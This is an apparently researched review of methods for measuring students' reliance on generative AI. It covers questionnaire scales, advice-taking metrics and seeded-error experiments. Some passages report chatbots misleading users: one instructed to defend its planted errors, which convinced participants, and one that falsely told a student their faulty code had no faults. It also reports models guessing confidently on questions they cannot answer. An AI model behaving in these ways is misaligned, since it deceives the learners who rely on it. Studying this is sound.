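**Measurement invariance** means that the items work the same way for different groups. Suppose students whose parents went to university think "accept outputs by default" includes accepting a suggested comma, while first-generation students think it means submitting whole paragraphs. First-generation students would then agree less often even if both groups behaved identically, so comparing their scores would be misleading.

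Researchers test for this in three steps. They check whether the same items group together in both populations (configural invariance), whether each item is equally strongly related to its factor (metric invariance), and whether students with the same level of reliance give the same average answers (scalar invariance). Group averages can be compared only if the questionnaire passes the last step. At each step, researchers constrain more of the model to be equal across the populations and measure how much the fit worsens. A fall of more than 0.01 in the comparative fit index (CFI) is the usual warning sign, and the largest fall in this study was 0.002.

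The result was good for all three comparisons the researchers made: women and men, first-generation and other students, and science and non-science majors. They had too few students to compare racial groups, and they did not compare native speakers with second-language writers. The test also cannot detect a group that understates every kind of reliance in the same way, because its answers look the same as those of a group that relies less.

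The correlation between critical evaluation and dependent reliance was only −0.09, which is a reason for caution. Hossain and Nawmi treat this as evidence that the two subscales measure different things. But the first subscale includes verifying facts and the second includes rarely questioning accuracy, so students who score high on the first should score clearly lower on the second. Light users may explain part of the weak correlation, because a student who hardly uses AI has little output to verify or accept and may disagree with both sets of items.

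Hossain and Nawmi recommend rewording one of the four planning items, about avoiding AI unless it serves a predetermined aim, because it had little in common with the other three. They also recommend a five-point scale because students did not distinguish "slightly disagree" from the neighbouring answers. The figures above apply only to the version they tested, which did not include these changes.

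### Two students with the same frequency of use

Maya and Tom are invented second-year history students who both use a chatbot for essays four days a week. Any question about frequency would put them in the same category. On the four dependent items, Maya answers 2, 1, 2 and 1, which average 1.50. Tom answers 6, 5, 6 and 6, which average 5.75. Their full profiles might be:

| Subscale | Maya | Tom |
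|---|---|---|
| Deliberate use | 5.25 | 2.00 |
| Critical evaluation | 6.25 | 2.25 |
| Instrumental | 4.00 | 5.50 |
| Dependent | 1.50 | 5.75 |
| Dialogic | 5.50 | 3.00 |

The 4.25-point gap on the dependent subscale is far larger than measurement error could plausibly explain. If Maya and Tom both answered accurately, a limit on hours of use would restrict them equally, while practice in checking sources would mainly help Tom.

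However, Maya's profile does not prove that she is learning what the course is meant to teach. One instrumental item covers having AI create an outline before drafting. Hossain and Nawmi group this with surface-level tasks such as rephrasing, but planning the argument may be the main skill a history essay is supposed to train. A lecturer who cares about that skill should look at the answer to this item separately, because the subscale average combines it with answers about less important tasks.

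### Two other scales

Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring undergraduate students' reliance on generative AI during problem-solving*, looked for patterns in the answers of students at a university in Singapore and then named them, rather than starting with types. In Hossain and Nawmi's summary, *reflective* use involves revising prompts and refining the output, and *cautious* use means noticing and reacting to the AI's errors. *Thoughtless* use includes copying the task into the chatbot and adopting the answer without major changes. *Collaborative* use involves relying on AI together with classmates, which makes sense because the students were solving problems in groups.

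The distinction between reflective and cautious use closely resembles the one between planning and checking in the GenAI-RTS. It is probably real, since the two teams worked in different countries and used different methods and tasks. Hou and colleagues also compared questionnaire answers with students' chat histories, which most teams don't do. But they did this only for high scorers, so they could not have found students who copied a lot and reported that they didn't.

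The AI Dependence Scale (AIDep-22), developed by Wu and colleagues, measures dependence as a psychological trait. Its 22 items cover emotional dependence ("I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI"), functional dependence ("I can no longer manage complex academic tasks without the assistance of AI"), cognitive dependence, and loss of control. Wu and colleagues tested it on two samples of 400 undergraduates at one university in southwest China. The model fit the second sample almost perfectly (CFI = 0.994, RMSEA = 0.018). *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* reports a weaker but still good fit in another group of undergraduates (CFI = 0.955, RMSEA = 0.052).

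The scores themselves are much harder to believe. The average was 3.94 out of 5, where Wu and colleagues label 3.50 or above high dependence, and the lowest score among the 800 students was 2.41. Yet more than half of these students used AI no more than twice a week. It is hard to see how so many could be unable to manage their work without a tool they used so rarely.

A likely contributor is *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire states. Wu and colleagues tried to prevent it by mixing statements about unpleasant feelings, such as anxiety without AI, with statements about pleasant ones, such as feeling supported by it. But agreeing with either kind raises the dependence score, so mixing them can't cancel out the tendency. Good fit doesn't rule out this bias, because it reflects the pattern of the answers and not whether their overall level is right.

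The comparisons between groups are also weaker than they appear. Men scored 4.01 and women 3.91, and Wu and colleagues conclude that men are more at risk. They mention configural and metric invariance between their two samples, without giving figures, but do not mention testing scalar invariance between men and women. A gap of a tenth of a point could easily come from differences in how men and women read the items.

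| Scale | What it measures | Students in validation | Subscale reliability | Most suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-RTS (Hossain and Nawmi) | Manner of reliance in writing | 382, United States | 0.75–0.88 | Essays and reports |
| Hou and colleagues | Manner of reliance in problem-solving | Samples of 730 to 1,173, Singapore | 0.65 or higher | Group problem-solving |
| AIDep-22 (Wu and colleagues) | Dependence as a trait | Two samples of 400, China | 0.86–0.89 | Research on distress and loss of control |

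Researchers who borrow a scale often change it. *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* used nine adapted AIDep-22 items and omitted emotional dependence as a separate dimension, so its scores cannot be compared with those from the full scale. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* used a Chinese version of a different dependence scale but no independent back-translation, a check in which a second translator puts the items back into the original language to expose changes in meaning. A shortened or translated version may not have the reliability and fit published for the original scale.

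### What surveys have found

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) examined how reliance on AI relates to students' habits of thinking. Between April and June 2025, they surveyed STEM students at five North American universities and kept 299 valid responses. The students rated their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it, and three habits in their coursework: reflection, the need to understand why something works, and critical thinking.

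Students who trusted AI more used it more routinely (path coefficient 0.64). Routine users reported less reflection (−0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need for understanding (−0.21). A coefficient of −0.66 means that a student one standard deviation above average in routine AI use is expected to score 0.66 standard deviations below average in reflection. Neither seniority nor previous experience with AI significantly changed these relationships, so the results give little reason to expect that students will grow out of over-reliance.

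The paper's exact numbers need some caution because two estimates fall outside their own confidence intervals. For the indirect link between trust and reflection, the estimate is −0.39, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.54 to −0.45. For the need for understanding, the estimate is negative but the interval is positive. These may be typing errors.

Choudhuri and colleagues also conclude that students who enjoy technology, tolerate risk and feel confident with computers are particularly vulnerable. Their analysis supports only the claims that these students use AI more and that students who use it more report less engagement. To show greater vulnerability, the researchers would have to find that the *same* amount of use goes with a larger drop in engagement among these students than among others.

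According to Hossain and Nawmi, Gerlich's survey in *AI Tools in Society* (2025) similarly linked frequent use of AI tools to lower critical-thinking scores, with cognitive offloading as the intermediate step.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning* (Manikonda, Si and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 students in 12 AI-related courses at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. It distinguished *cognitive reliance*, or using AI to organise, combine and evaluate information, from *early reliance*, or turning to AI before thinking, searching or asking an instructor. On a four-point scale, cognitive reliance averaged 2.76 and early reliance 2.22. Students who reported more early reliance tended to report more academic benefits, such as better grades and a manageable workload, but also more negative effects, such as lower motivation and harm to critical thinking. Both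 could be true, since using AI early can improve a student's mark on one assignment but leave them less able to do later work.

The team also sorted the students into four clusters: heavy users who reported many benefits, light users who reported few, and two groups of moderate users who differed in how much they thought they gained. The heavier users were generally less confident about working without AI.

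Manikonda and colleagues replaced every "not applicable" answer with 2.5, the middle of the scale, which makes these results harder to interpret. A student who answered "not applicable" to all the early-reliance questions because they never used AI would score as more reliant than the average respondent. The researchers do not report how many students this affected.

A Chinese newspaper poll shows how much the phrasing of a question matters. In *超九成受访大学生将AI作为“全能学伴”* ("Over 90% of students surveyed use AI as an all-round study partner"), Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported on a *China Youth Daily* poll with 1,032 valid responses from students. When asked about the effects of long-term use, 49.03% agreed that they habitually relied on AI when they met a problem and were unwilling to work it out themselves. When asked how they used AI's output, only 9.59% said they used it after small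 changes, and 1.74% said they used it almost unedited.

The share of the students who over-rely on AI is therefore about half or about one in nine, depending on the question. Both figures can be true, because a student can ask AI first and still rewrite everything it produces. Liu and colleagues do not explain how the newspaper recruited its respondents, so neither figure is a good estimate for Chinese students in general. A university that wants to track a trend should use the same wording each time.

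### Why students misjudge their own reliance

Few students describe themselves as dependent when asked about uncritical use. In the GenAI-RTS survey, the average score for dependent reliance was 2.64, on the "disagree" side of the scale, and it was the highest score for only 17 of the 382 students. Those 17 are not a count of all dependent students, because a student with 5.5 for dependent reliance and 6 for dialogic reliance would count as dialogic. At Rensselaer, students rated their confidence in completing tasks without AI at 3.28 out of 4, and their ability and habit of evaluating its output at 3.52.

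In the GenAI-RTS interviews, seven of the 14 students described handing over their work wholesale, but all seven placed it in the past. One, under the pseudonym Destiny, said, "I used to use AI to do almost all of my assignments". These students may have changed. They may also have found it easier to admit to a habit they had given up, or have recognised it only in hindsight. Hossain and Nawmi accept that their scale may underestimate current dependence for this reason.

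A more basic problem is that questionnaires can't easily measure how often students accept wrong answers, because students can't report errors they didn't notice and would probably have corrected those they did. A student can therefore honestly agree that they check AI's output and still miss half of its mistakes. Researchers also measure behaviour because chat logs can at least show whether a student questioned an answer.

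Low reported use can mislead in the opposite direction. One interviewee had cut back on AI after a disputed accusation of academic misconduct, not as a learning strategy. On the questionnaire, this fear could look like self-discipline. Hossain and Nawmi warn against using the scale to look for cheating. Doing so would give students another reason to hide how they use AI.

### Predictors and outcomes from the same form

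Many surveys measure both the supposed cause and the supposed effect by asking the same students on the same day. Anything that affects all of a student's answers can then create a correlation, a problem known as *common method bias*. One source is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with every statement. Students who do this would report both high AI use and high reflection, which would push the correlation upwards, so acquiescence would be a poor explanation for the negative correlation that Choudhuri and colleagues found. Self-image is a more plausible source. Students who think of themselves as diligent may overstate their reflection and understate their use of AI, which would make the negative relationship look stronger than it is.

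Choudhuri and colleagues checked for common method bias. In one test, a single factor explained 26.6% of the variation in the answers, well below the usual threshold of 50%. But this test detects only severe cases, and a much smaller bias could still inflate a coefficient.

Sometimes the questions for the predictor and the outcome overlap. In the GenAI-RTS study, dependent reliance had a correlation of 0.64 with confidence in writing, but the outcome items were about what students achieve *using* AI, so the result does not mean that dependent students are confident writers. Similar overlap may explain a contradiction in the literature. Wu and colleagues found that more dependent students had less confidence in their academic abilities, with a correlation of −0.46, while Dagnino and colleagues describe two studies in which over-reliance was associated with more confidence. In one of them,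 the researchers had mixed confidence in oneself with belief in the AI's effectiveness.

A university can avoid much of this by measuring the outcome without a questionnaire, for example with a supervised exam or a marker who does not know the questionnaire scores. It would still not know whether AI use or weak reflection came first. Routine use of AI may weaken reflection, but students who never liked reflecting may also be the first to adopt a tool that spares them the effort. A heavy workload could cause both. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they can report only associations. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they write of how AI use "affected" students, and they propose a "cognitive debt cycle" in which use weakens thinking and weaker thinkers then need more AI.

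Testing for such a cycle would require at least two surveys of the same students, for example in October and March. If heavy users in October reflected less by March than light users who had started at the same level of reflection, that would support the idea that AI use reduces reflection. If the students who reflected less in October had increased their AI use the most by March, that would support the reverse explanation. Both could happen at once. Even then, another change, such as starting a part-time job in November, could have led a student both to use AI more and to reflect less.

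## Measuring reliance from behaviour

People's ratings of their own reliance only roughly predict their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), ratings of how far people relied on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, accounting for only about 18% of the variation. Researchers therefore have to observe what students do with an AI's answers. Most methods for doing this come from laboratory studies of decision-making, where every question has a right answer, and they need a good deal of adapting to suit a university course.

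### Answer, advice, answer again

In the standard experiment, a student answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists first used this design, called the judge-advisor framework, to study how people take advice from one another. Studies that put an AI in the advisor's place surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025).

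The simplest measure is *agreement*, the share of final answers that match the AI's. It doesn't even require a first answer, but it also counts students who would have given the same answer anyway. The *switch fraction* avoids this by measuring how often students abandon their first answer for the AI's, usually among the cases where the two differed. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the *weight of advice*:

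weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a student guesses that 40% of adults in a country have a degree, the AI says 60%, and the student settles on 55%. The student has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the AI's answer, so the weight of advice is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A student who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The formula gives no result when the student's first answer equals the advice.

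None of these measures shows whether the student was right to follow the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed a pair of measures that take correctness into account:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

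Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a student with perfect judgement would score 1 on each. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

### What raw agreement hides

Imagine a class that produces 50 cases in which the student and the AI disagree and one of them is right:

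| | Student switches | Student keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, AI right (30 cases) | 24 (correct reliance on the AI) | 6 (under-reliance) |
| First answer right, AI wrong (20 cases) | 12 (over-reliance) | 8 (correct self-reliance) |

Relative AI reliance is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.80, and relative self-reliance is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.40. These students usually accept good advice but give up most of their right answers when the AI contradicts them.

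Raw agreement is 36 out of 50, or 72%. Another class could switch in all 30 cases where the AI is right and in only 6 of the 20 where it is wrong. Its agreement and switch fraction would also both be 72%, but its relative self-reliance would be 0.70. Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to reliance. If the researchers add 50 easy questions that every student and the AI get right, agreement in the original class rises to 86%, although the AI influenced none of the new answers.

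Marks can hide the problem too. The AI helped the original class on average, raising its right answers from 20 out of 50 to 32, but students also abandoned 12 answers that had been right. A lecturer who looked only at accuracy would miss those losses. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) warns that researchers often conflate reliance with decision quality in this way.

Experiments show why both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures are necessary. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples with the AI's advice had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw only the features behind the advice, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0%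 of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out the eight possible combinations of right and wrong first answers, advice and final answers. Schemmer and colleagues' measures use only the four in which either the student's first answer or the AI's advice is right, but not both. The measures are also much more useful for a class than for an individual, because a weak student who rarely has a right first answer gives researchers few chances to observe self-reliance. If that student receives wrong advice after a right first answer just twice, the only possible self-reliance scores are 0, 0.5 and 1.

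### Essays and unfamiliar material

The design requires students to give an answer before they use the chatbot. Students who are learning something new often don't have one, and may go to the chatbot because they don't know where to begin. Researchers can make them guess, but committing to a guess may lead students to defend it, or to think harder about the problem than they would at home. The experiment would then measure reliance under conditions that rarely occur.

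Essay writing poses a different problem because students have no single recommendation to accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a chatbot can influence how students frame a topic without recommending anything.

For such tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's output ends up in the student's work. One option is *normalised edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the text. If a student pastes in a 200-word paragraph and replaces 30 of the words, the distance is 30 ÷ 200, or 0.15. If a student rewrites every sentence, the distance is close to 1, but the whole argument may still come from the AI. Measures of *semantic similarity*, which compare meanings instead of wording, can detect some of this borrowing. Researchers can also track whether the student adopts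 more or less of the AI's output over a conversation and whether they open any of the sources.

However, measuring how much AI output a student adopted does not show whether the output was worth adopting. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by outcomes, and define over-reliance as relying on the AI and failing to achieve the desired result. In education, this depends on whose desired result counts, because a student who copies a good essay gets the result they wanted, while the lecturer who set the essay to teach writing does not.

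### Coding whole conversations

In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) measured reliance without a first answer. In autumn 2023, they built ChatGPT-4 into a quiz application for courses in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health at Johns Hopkins University. For 30 minutes of a session, the chatbot replaced the peers students normally worked with. The team collected 315 conversations, each about one quiz problem, from 182 students.

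The researchers coded each conversation on four questions: whether ChatGPT was factually correct, whether it addressed what the student had asked, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final quiz answer was right. A code of 1-1-1-1 means yes to all four and counts as appropriate reliance. A code of 1-1-1-0, which they call "failed application", means the student followed good guidance but still got the problem wrong. In their example, ChatGPT correctly told a student that the change in entropy is heat divided by temperature, but the student divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently without converting the temperature from Celsius to kelvin.

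The most common outcomes were appropriate reliance (65 conversations) and failed application (66). Zheng and colleagues concluded that reliance was low overall and that students did not over-rely. In 46 conversations, students ignored correct, relevant help and then failed, compared with only 14 in which they followed wrong or irrelevant help and failed.

These counts are misleading, because ChatGPT gave students many more chances to reject good answers than to accept bad ones. Regrouping the published counts gives a fairer comparison:

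| ChatGPT's answer | Conversations | Student followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) |
| Correct but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) |
| Factually wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) |

Students were very good at ignoring answers that didn't address the question, but they followed wrong answers almost as often as right ones. This pattern looks much more like over-reliance than the original conclusion suggests.

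The coding leaves some doubt about that too. A conversation counted as wrong if it contained any factual error, and 17 of the 30 students who followed a "wrong" answer solved the quiz problem. Some of them probably took a sound method from a conversation with one error. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, coded each conversation for correctness, relevance and whether the student followed the advice. Its labels matched human ones more than 85% of the time, but the researchers checked this on fewer than 30 conversations. Whether a student "followed" advice is also hard to judge. The student in the entropy example is coded as following the chatbot, but the paper's own explanation describes the student as not following it.

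The study's age is probably the main reason not to generalise from it. The students had little experience with ChatGPT, had just lost their human helpers, and in 87 of 182 cases used the chatbot for only one problem. Their low reliance in 2023 is poor evidence about students in 2026, nearly all of whom use generative AI.

### How students ask and what they do with the reply

Jin and colleagues, who studied the 79 web programming students, separate two decisions that a single "followed" code combines. A student decides how to ask for help and then what to do with the reply. Their framework, RelianceScope, grades each decision at three levels:

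| Level | Asking for help | Using the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Pastes in the task or asks for the answer | Copies the reply, or reads it and moves on |
| Active | Asks about a specific error or concept | Customises the code, corrects a draft or asks for clarification |
| Constructive | Asks for a hint or an example, or tests a hypothesis | Experiments with the reply or writes a new version independently |

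Combining the levels gives a grid of nine patterns. The unit of analysis is a run of messages about one piece of knowledge, together with the student's code edits from the same period. The edits are needed to tell whether the student pasted the reply or wrote something else, because a chat log doesn't record what happens after the reply appears.

The pattern showing the most reliance in the grid, passive on both sides, made up 44% of the 427 segments. In 46 segments, students pasted the instructions into the chatbot and then pasted its reply into their code. Students rarely changed their approach, and one passive exchange tended to lead to another.

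Two features of the study probably made this figure too low. Jin and colleagues instructed their chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o mini, not to give the full answer code at once. They also excluded 11 logs in which students had pasted in code from elsewhere, presumably from a general-purpose chatbot, and those students may have been among the most reliant.

Each segment in which a student asked a specific question but used the reply passively was associated with a score about 0.6 points lower on a ten-point test taken straight after the activity. Scores were about 0.4 points higher for each segment in which a student asked passively but built something from the reply. What students did with the reply may therefore matter more than how well they asked. But the most reliant pattern had almost no relationship with the score. Students averaged 9 out of 10 on the test, which left little room for differences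 to appear. The researchers also estimated nine relationships from at most 79 students, which is too few for firm conclusions about any of them.

The human coders agreed on 83.6% of the codes for asking but only 71.6% of the codes for using the reply. A university that adopts the grid should first have two people code a sample and report how often they agree.

### Copying and reading traces

Coding conversations by hand takes time, so some researchers look for signs of over-reliance in clicks, scrolling and pasting. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded these with a browser extension while 77 people from two universities worked with a GPT-4 chatbot. The participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, and had 15 minutes for each trial.

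The chatbot's answers contained planted misinformation, including 11 errors about the article and 20 about Copenhagen. For these two tasks, a participant's over-reliance score was the share of the errors that remained in the final work. For the survival task, the score was based on how much worse the participant's ranking was with the chatbot than without it.

Software then grouped similar stretches of behaviour, and the researchers looked for groups with unusually high or low scores. In the travel task, high scorers copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit the text. Low scorers pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text. People who started the article or travel task by reading the instructions, before using the chatbot, tended to have low scores. In the survival task, high scorers went back to the chatbot for each item in the ranking,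 while low scorers read its answer and then completed the ranking on their own.

One group of nine people paused over the survival task, questioned the chatbot about points they doubted, and then accepted its answer anyway. One participant reported discussing a disagreement with it, "and it convinced me". Asking a follow-up question, which the RelianceScope grid would count as active use, therefore does not guarantee good judgement. However, Liu and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to stand by its errors when challenged in the article task, and to justify them in the other tasks. A chatbot that admitted its mistakes would probably have convinced fewer people.

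None of these traces is ready to be used to flag over-reliance. Most of the patterns appeared in only one of the three tasks, and Liu and colleagues say they have too little data for a predictive model. A student may also paste quickly because a deadline is near, or to save the text in a notes file and check it later.

### Planted errors while students learn

When researchers seed errors, they know what the mistake is and every participant has the chance to catch it, unlike with ordinary logs. In the study most relevant to universities, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and placed it in an online course with practice problems. For some learners, the chatbot made specific factual errors about the topic they were studying.

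The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, could use the chatbot as they liked and also had an online textbook and a search engine. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants received a small bonus for using it successfully. These are better conditions for catching mistakes than most students have at home.

Even so, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university. Learners who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who did not. Undetected errors also reduced learners' confidence in their own ability.

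A learner may notice an error and not bother to press the button to report it. This is unlikely to explain most of the missing reports, because accuracy also fell, and people who had noticed the errors would not have based their answers on them. The design was quasi-experimental, which usually means that researchers did not assign participants entirely at random, so Li and colleagues relied partly on statistical adjustment to estimate the effects. Small differences between the groups could not easily explain a gap of at least 30 percentage points.

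The errors affected some learners more than others. Learners with little experience of chatbots and non-native speakers of English were less likely to report them. Women and learners with less prior knowledge of statistics had larger drops in accuracy. A chatbot that gives every student the same wrong answer is not biased in its output, but it can still widen the gaps between groups. A university that reports only the average effect of errors would miss these differences.

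Interviews and survey answers helped explain the low detection rate. Some learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which does little to protect a beginner. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. Learners who trusted it less reported its errors more often. Li suggests using such chatbots for revision rather than when students first meet a concept. The team has since examined two alternative chatbot designs in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026).

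### Why detection rates differ so much

Other studies have produced far more encouraging results. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four solutions written by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Two were right, and two contained errors the model had made on its own. If anything, the students were too suspicious. They accepted the wrong solutions only 7.9% of the time (6 of 76 judgements) and rejected the right ones 21.1% of the time (16 of 76). One sentence in the paper reverses this pattern, but the discussion section describes it correctly.

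The difference from Li and colleagues' 15% is large, and the task probably explains much of it. Deutsch and Oca asked students directly whether each solution was correct, and half of the solutions were wrong. Li and colleagues' learners were trying to understand statistics and had to think of checking by themselves. The engineering students had also taken, or were taking, a course on the relevant material. The contrast suggests that many students can find a mistake when told to look for one, but seldom look while using the AI for something else. A university that wants to measure everyday reliance should therefore use a test that doesn't ask students to look for errors.

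Deutsch and Oca also found that students who used AI more often judged the solutions less accurately, with a correlation of −0.364. This is only weak evidence, because the study had 38 students and four questions each. Frequent use could make people less careful, or students who find physics difficult could use AI more.

How often feedback is wrong also matters. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners in 2025 to one of four versions of a mathematics tutor. One version gave no feedback. In the other three, none, half or all of the feedback contained errors. Learners whose feedback was always right or always wrong improved more between the pre-test and the post-test than those who got no feedback. The researchers did not find this advantage for learners whose feedback was wrong half the time.

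Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners with constant errors noticed a problem and worked harder on the feedback. These learners did spend more time on the problems and report more confusion. The trial doesn't show that bad feedback is good for students, because learners answered identical questions before and after, and long-term effects were not covered. The lack of a clear benefit at a 50% error rate also doesn't prove that feedback that is wrong half the time is worse than feedback that is always wrong. But the result is consistent with the idea that a tutor that is usually right is more dangerous than one that is obviously broken. The published abstract gives conflicting accounts of how learners felt about the errors, reporting both that they found the always-wrong feedback most useful and that perceived usefulness fell as errors increased.

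Warning people that an AI can make mistakes can change their behaviour even when it makes none. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports a study of 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 in Tokyo. Some read that the AI tutor could make mistakes, and the others read only that they should pay attention to its messages. The tutor made no mistakes for either group. Pupils who saw the warning asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others, but they did not make significantly fewer errors. A consent form that mentions possible AI mistakes could have a similar effect in a seeded-error study, so all groups should see the same wording. Researchers can explain the planted errors afterwards.

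### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments and uses "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. Across three studies, 1,372 people answered questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

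In Study 1, a group of 121 people worked alone, while another 238 could consult GPT-4o if they wished. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short justification each time.

| | Worked alone | AI gave right answers | AI gave wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the AI | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed it, if consulted | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
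| Answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure is not the share of people whom the AI misled, because many participants who "followed" the AI would have made the same mistake without it. More than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong, and the AI's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of first. The experiment's data also cannot be used to calculate Schemmer and colleagues' relative self-reliance, because participants did not record an answer before seeing the AI's.

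A better measure of the harm is the drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong, from 45.8% to 31.5%, or about 14 percentage points. This average includes trials on which people never opened the chat, so the drop was probably larger among those who did. Accuracy rose by 25 points when the AI was right, so a tool with a low error rate would have improved the group's results overall.

People with access to the AI were on average 77.0% confident in their answers, compared with 65.3% for those working alone, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

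Shaw and Nave tested time pressure in Study 2, and payment for right answers with immediate feedback in Study 3. Both changed how well people did, and the incentives may have reduced surrender somewhat, but wrong AI answers still lowered accuracy. This suggests that raising the stakes will not be enough to make university students check AI answers.

The term "surrender" implies more than the data show, however. The researchers observed which answers people gave, not how they reached them. Someone who read the justification, thought about it and was fooled looks the same in the results as someone who copied the number immediately.

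### Are planted errors still realistic?

Models make fewer mistakes than when most of these studies took place, so a chatbot that is wrong half the time now seems artificial. But some leading models still guess when they cannot answer correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave figures of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

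These rates cover only the questions that the model did not get right, so they are not overall error rates. Suppose a student asks 200 questions in a term and the model cannot answer 10 of them. A model with a guessing rate of 59% would give the student about six wrong answers that look like all the others, while one with a rate of 4% would probably give none. Planting a confident false statement in a study is therefore still realistic for at least some of the leading models, but planting one in every second reply is not.

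Generative AI also still makes mistakes often in some kinds of teaching. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), researchers coded 1,170 classroom cases in which Google's Gemini helped children with programming tasks in Scratch. Of these, 555 contained a mistake, and Gemini missed it in 371, or about two-thirds. The children worked by voice and shared screen, which is harder for a model than a typed question.

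Natural errors can also be ones that researchers would not think to plant. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), a chatbot failed several times to correct faulty code, then told the student that the code had no faults and that the exercise therefore had no solution. A student who believed this would blame the lecturer instead of the chatbot.

Studying only natural errors would be better if there were enough of them. With an error rate of 3%, 200 students who ask five questions each would encounter about 30 errors, nearly all of them different and each seen by one student, so researchers could not tell whether a missed error was hard to spot or the student was careless. Planting the same error for everyone solves this problem. Deutsch and Oca's approach of collecting a current model's real mistakes and showing them to every student seems the best compromise. One or two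 such mistakes in a long session of mostly correct help would be closer to ordinary use than most experiments so far.

Unrealistic features of past studies probably distort their results in both directions. Frequent errors can make people more cautious, as may have happened in Steinbach and colleagues' trial, which would make students look more careful than they are. Tempting errors, and chatbots that stick to their answers when challenged, make them look less careful. Ibrahim and colleagues add that more capable models' mistakes are harder to detect because the output is more convincing. If so, acceptance rates from experiments with GPT-4o could underestimate the rates for models of late 2026.

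A seeded-error test measures how often students accept a model's mistakes. To estimate how many mistakes students adopt in practice, a university has to multiply that rate by the model's error rate on the university's coursework. If 3 answers in 100 are wrong and students accept 80% of those, they adopt 2.4 mistakes per 100 answers. If a better model gets 1 answer in 100 wrong, and students who have grown used to its accuracy accept 95% of its mistakes, they adopt 0.95 per 100 answers, even though they catch a smaller share of the mistakes.

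## Testing what students can do without the AI

The biology student who copied out a correct confidence interval would pass any seeded-error test, because the AI made no mistake to catch. To find out whether such students learn less, researchers have to test them without the AI. In the strongest version of this design, researchers randomly choose who may use AI while studying, then give everyone the same test without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in ability, motivation and experience with AI, so if the difference in scores is too large to be luck, access to AI probably caused it.

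Experiments that test students without the AI give the most direct evidence on lost learning, but their results conflict. School pupils in Turkey who practised mathematics with a chatbot did worse on the exam that followed, while undergraduates in the United States who studied a new topic with one did better.

### Choices in the design

*Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) is about whether better work with generative AI leads to lasting knowledge and skill. Several decisions affect how well an experiment can answer that question.

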